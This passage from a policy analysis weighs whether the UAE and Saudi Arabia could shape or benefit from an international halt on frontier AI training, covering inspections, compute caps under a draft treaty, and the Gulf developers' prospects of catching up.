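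If the United States and China agreed on a halt, neither Gulf state could prevent it, and both would need chips from the countries in the agreement. A global halt would fail if the United States refused, whatever the Gulf states wanted. The sceptics are therefore largely right that the Gulf states would not determine whether a halt happens.

The UAE has some freedom to differ from Washington in what it says. It signed the Paris summit statement that Washington refused to sign, and the September call for an institution that Trump would not support. It has not shown similar independence when chips were at stake.

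The two states could still affect how well a halt worked. Inspectors would need their consent to enter data centres, which would matter more if the UAE spreads its computing over many sites. The states' funds could finance developers in countries outside an agreement, or refuse to. If governments negotiated in a forum that required consensus, Saudi Arabia could delay the text as it has delayed climate agreements. The sponsors of a halt could proceed without the two states but would do well to consult them early.

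### Could a halt give the Gulf time to catch up?

A halt could benefit countries that have money and energy but trail in AI models. Leading developers would have to stop, while G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Humain could keep improving smaller models below the draft treaty's limit. A training run at that limit would need so few chips that American companies could no longer get ahead by outspending the Gulf developers.

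However, catching up would be slow. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations would need a little over six years to match an existing model trained with 10²⁷. The draft treaty would also restrict research, which would slow improvements in efficiency. Established developers could use the same algorithms, and they employ more of the people who know how to improve them.

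A low cap would also devalue the Gulf's strengths. The two states are rich in capital, land and power, which matter most when developers want enormous clusters. If a competitive training run needed only a quarter of a megawatt, a country with skilled researchers and a modest data centre could do as well as one with a 5 GW campus. The UAE, which trains few of its AI specialists at home, would lose one of its main advantages in developing models.

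The time gained from a halt would be more useful for adopting AI than for building it. Ministries, hospitals and oil companies could learn to use existing models before better ones replaced them, and universities could train more specialists. Saudi Arabia would gain more from the delay than the UAE, as long as chip sales continued. Humain could connect its sites to the grid and order newer chips once the rules were clear, while G42's first 100,000 chips would be losing value from the day they were switched on.
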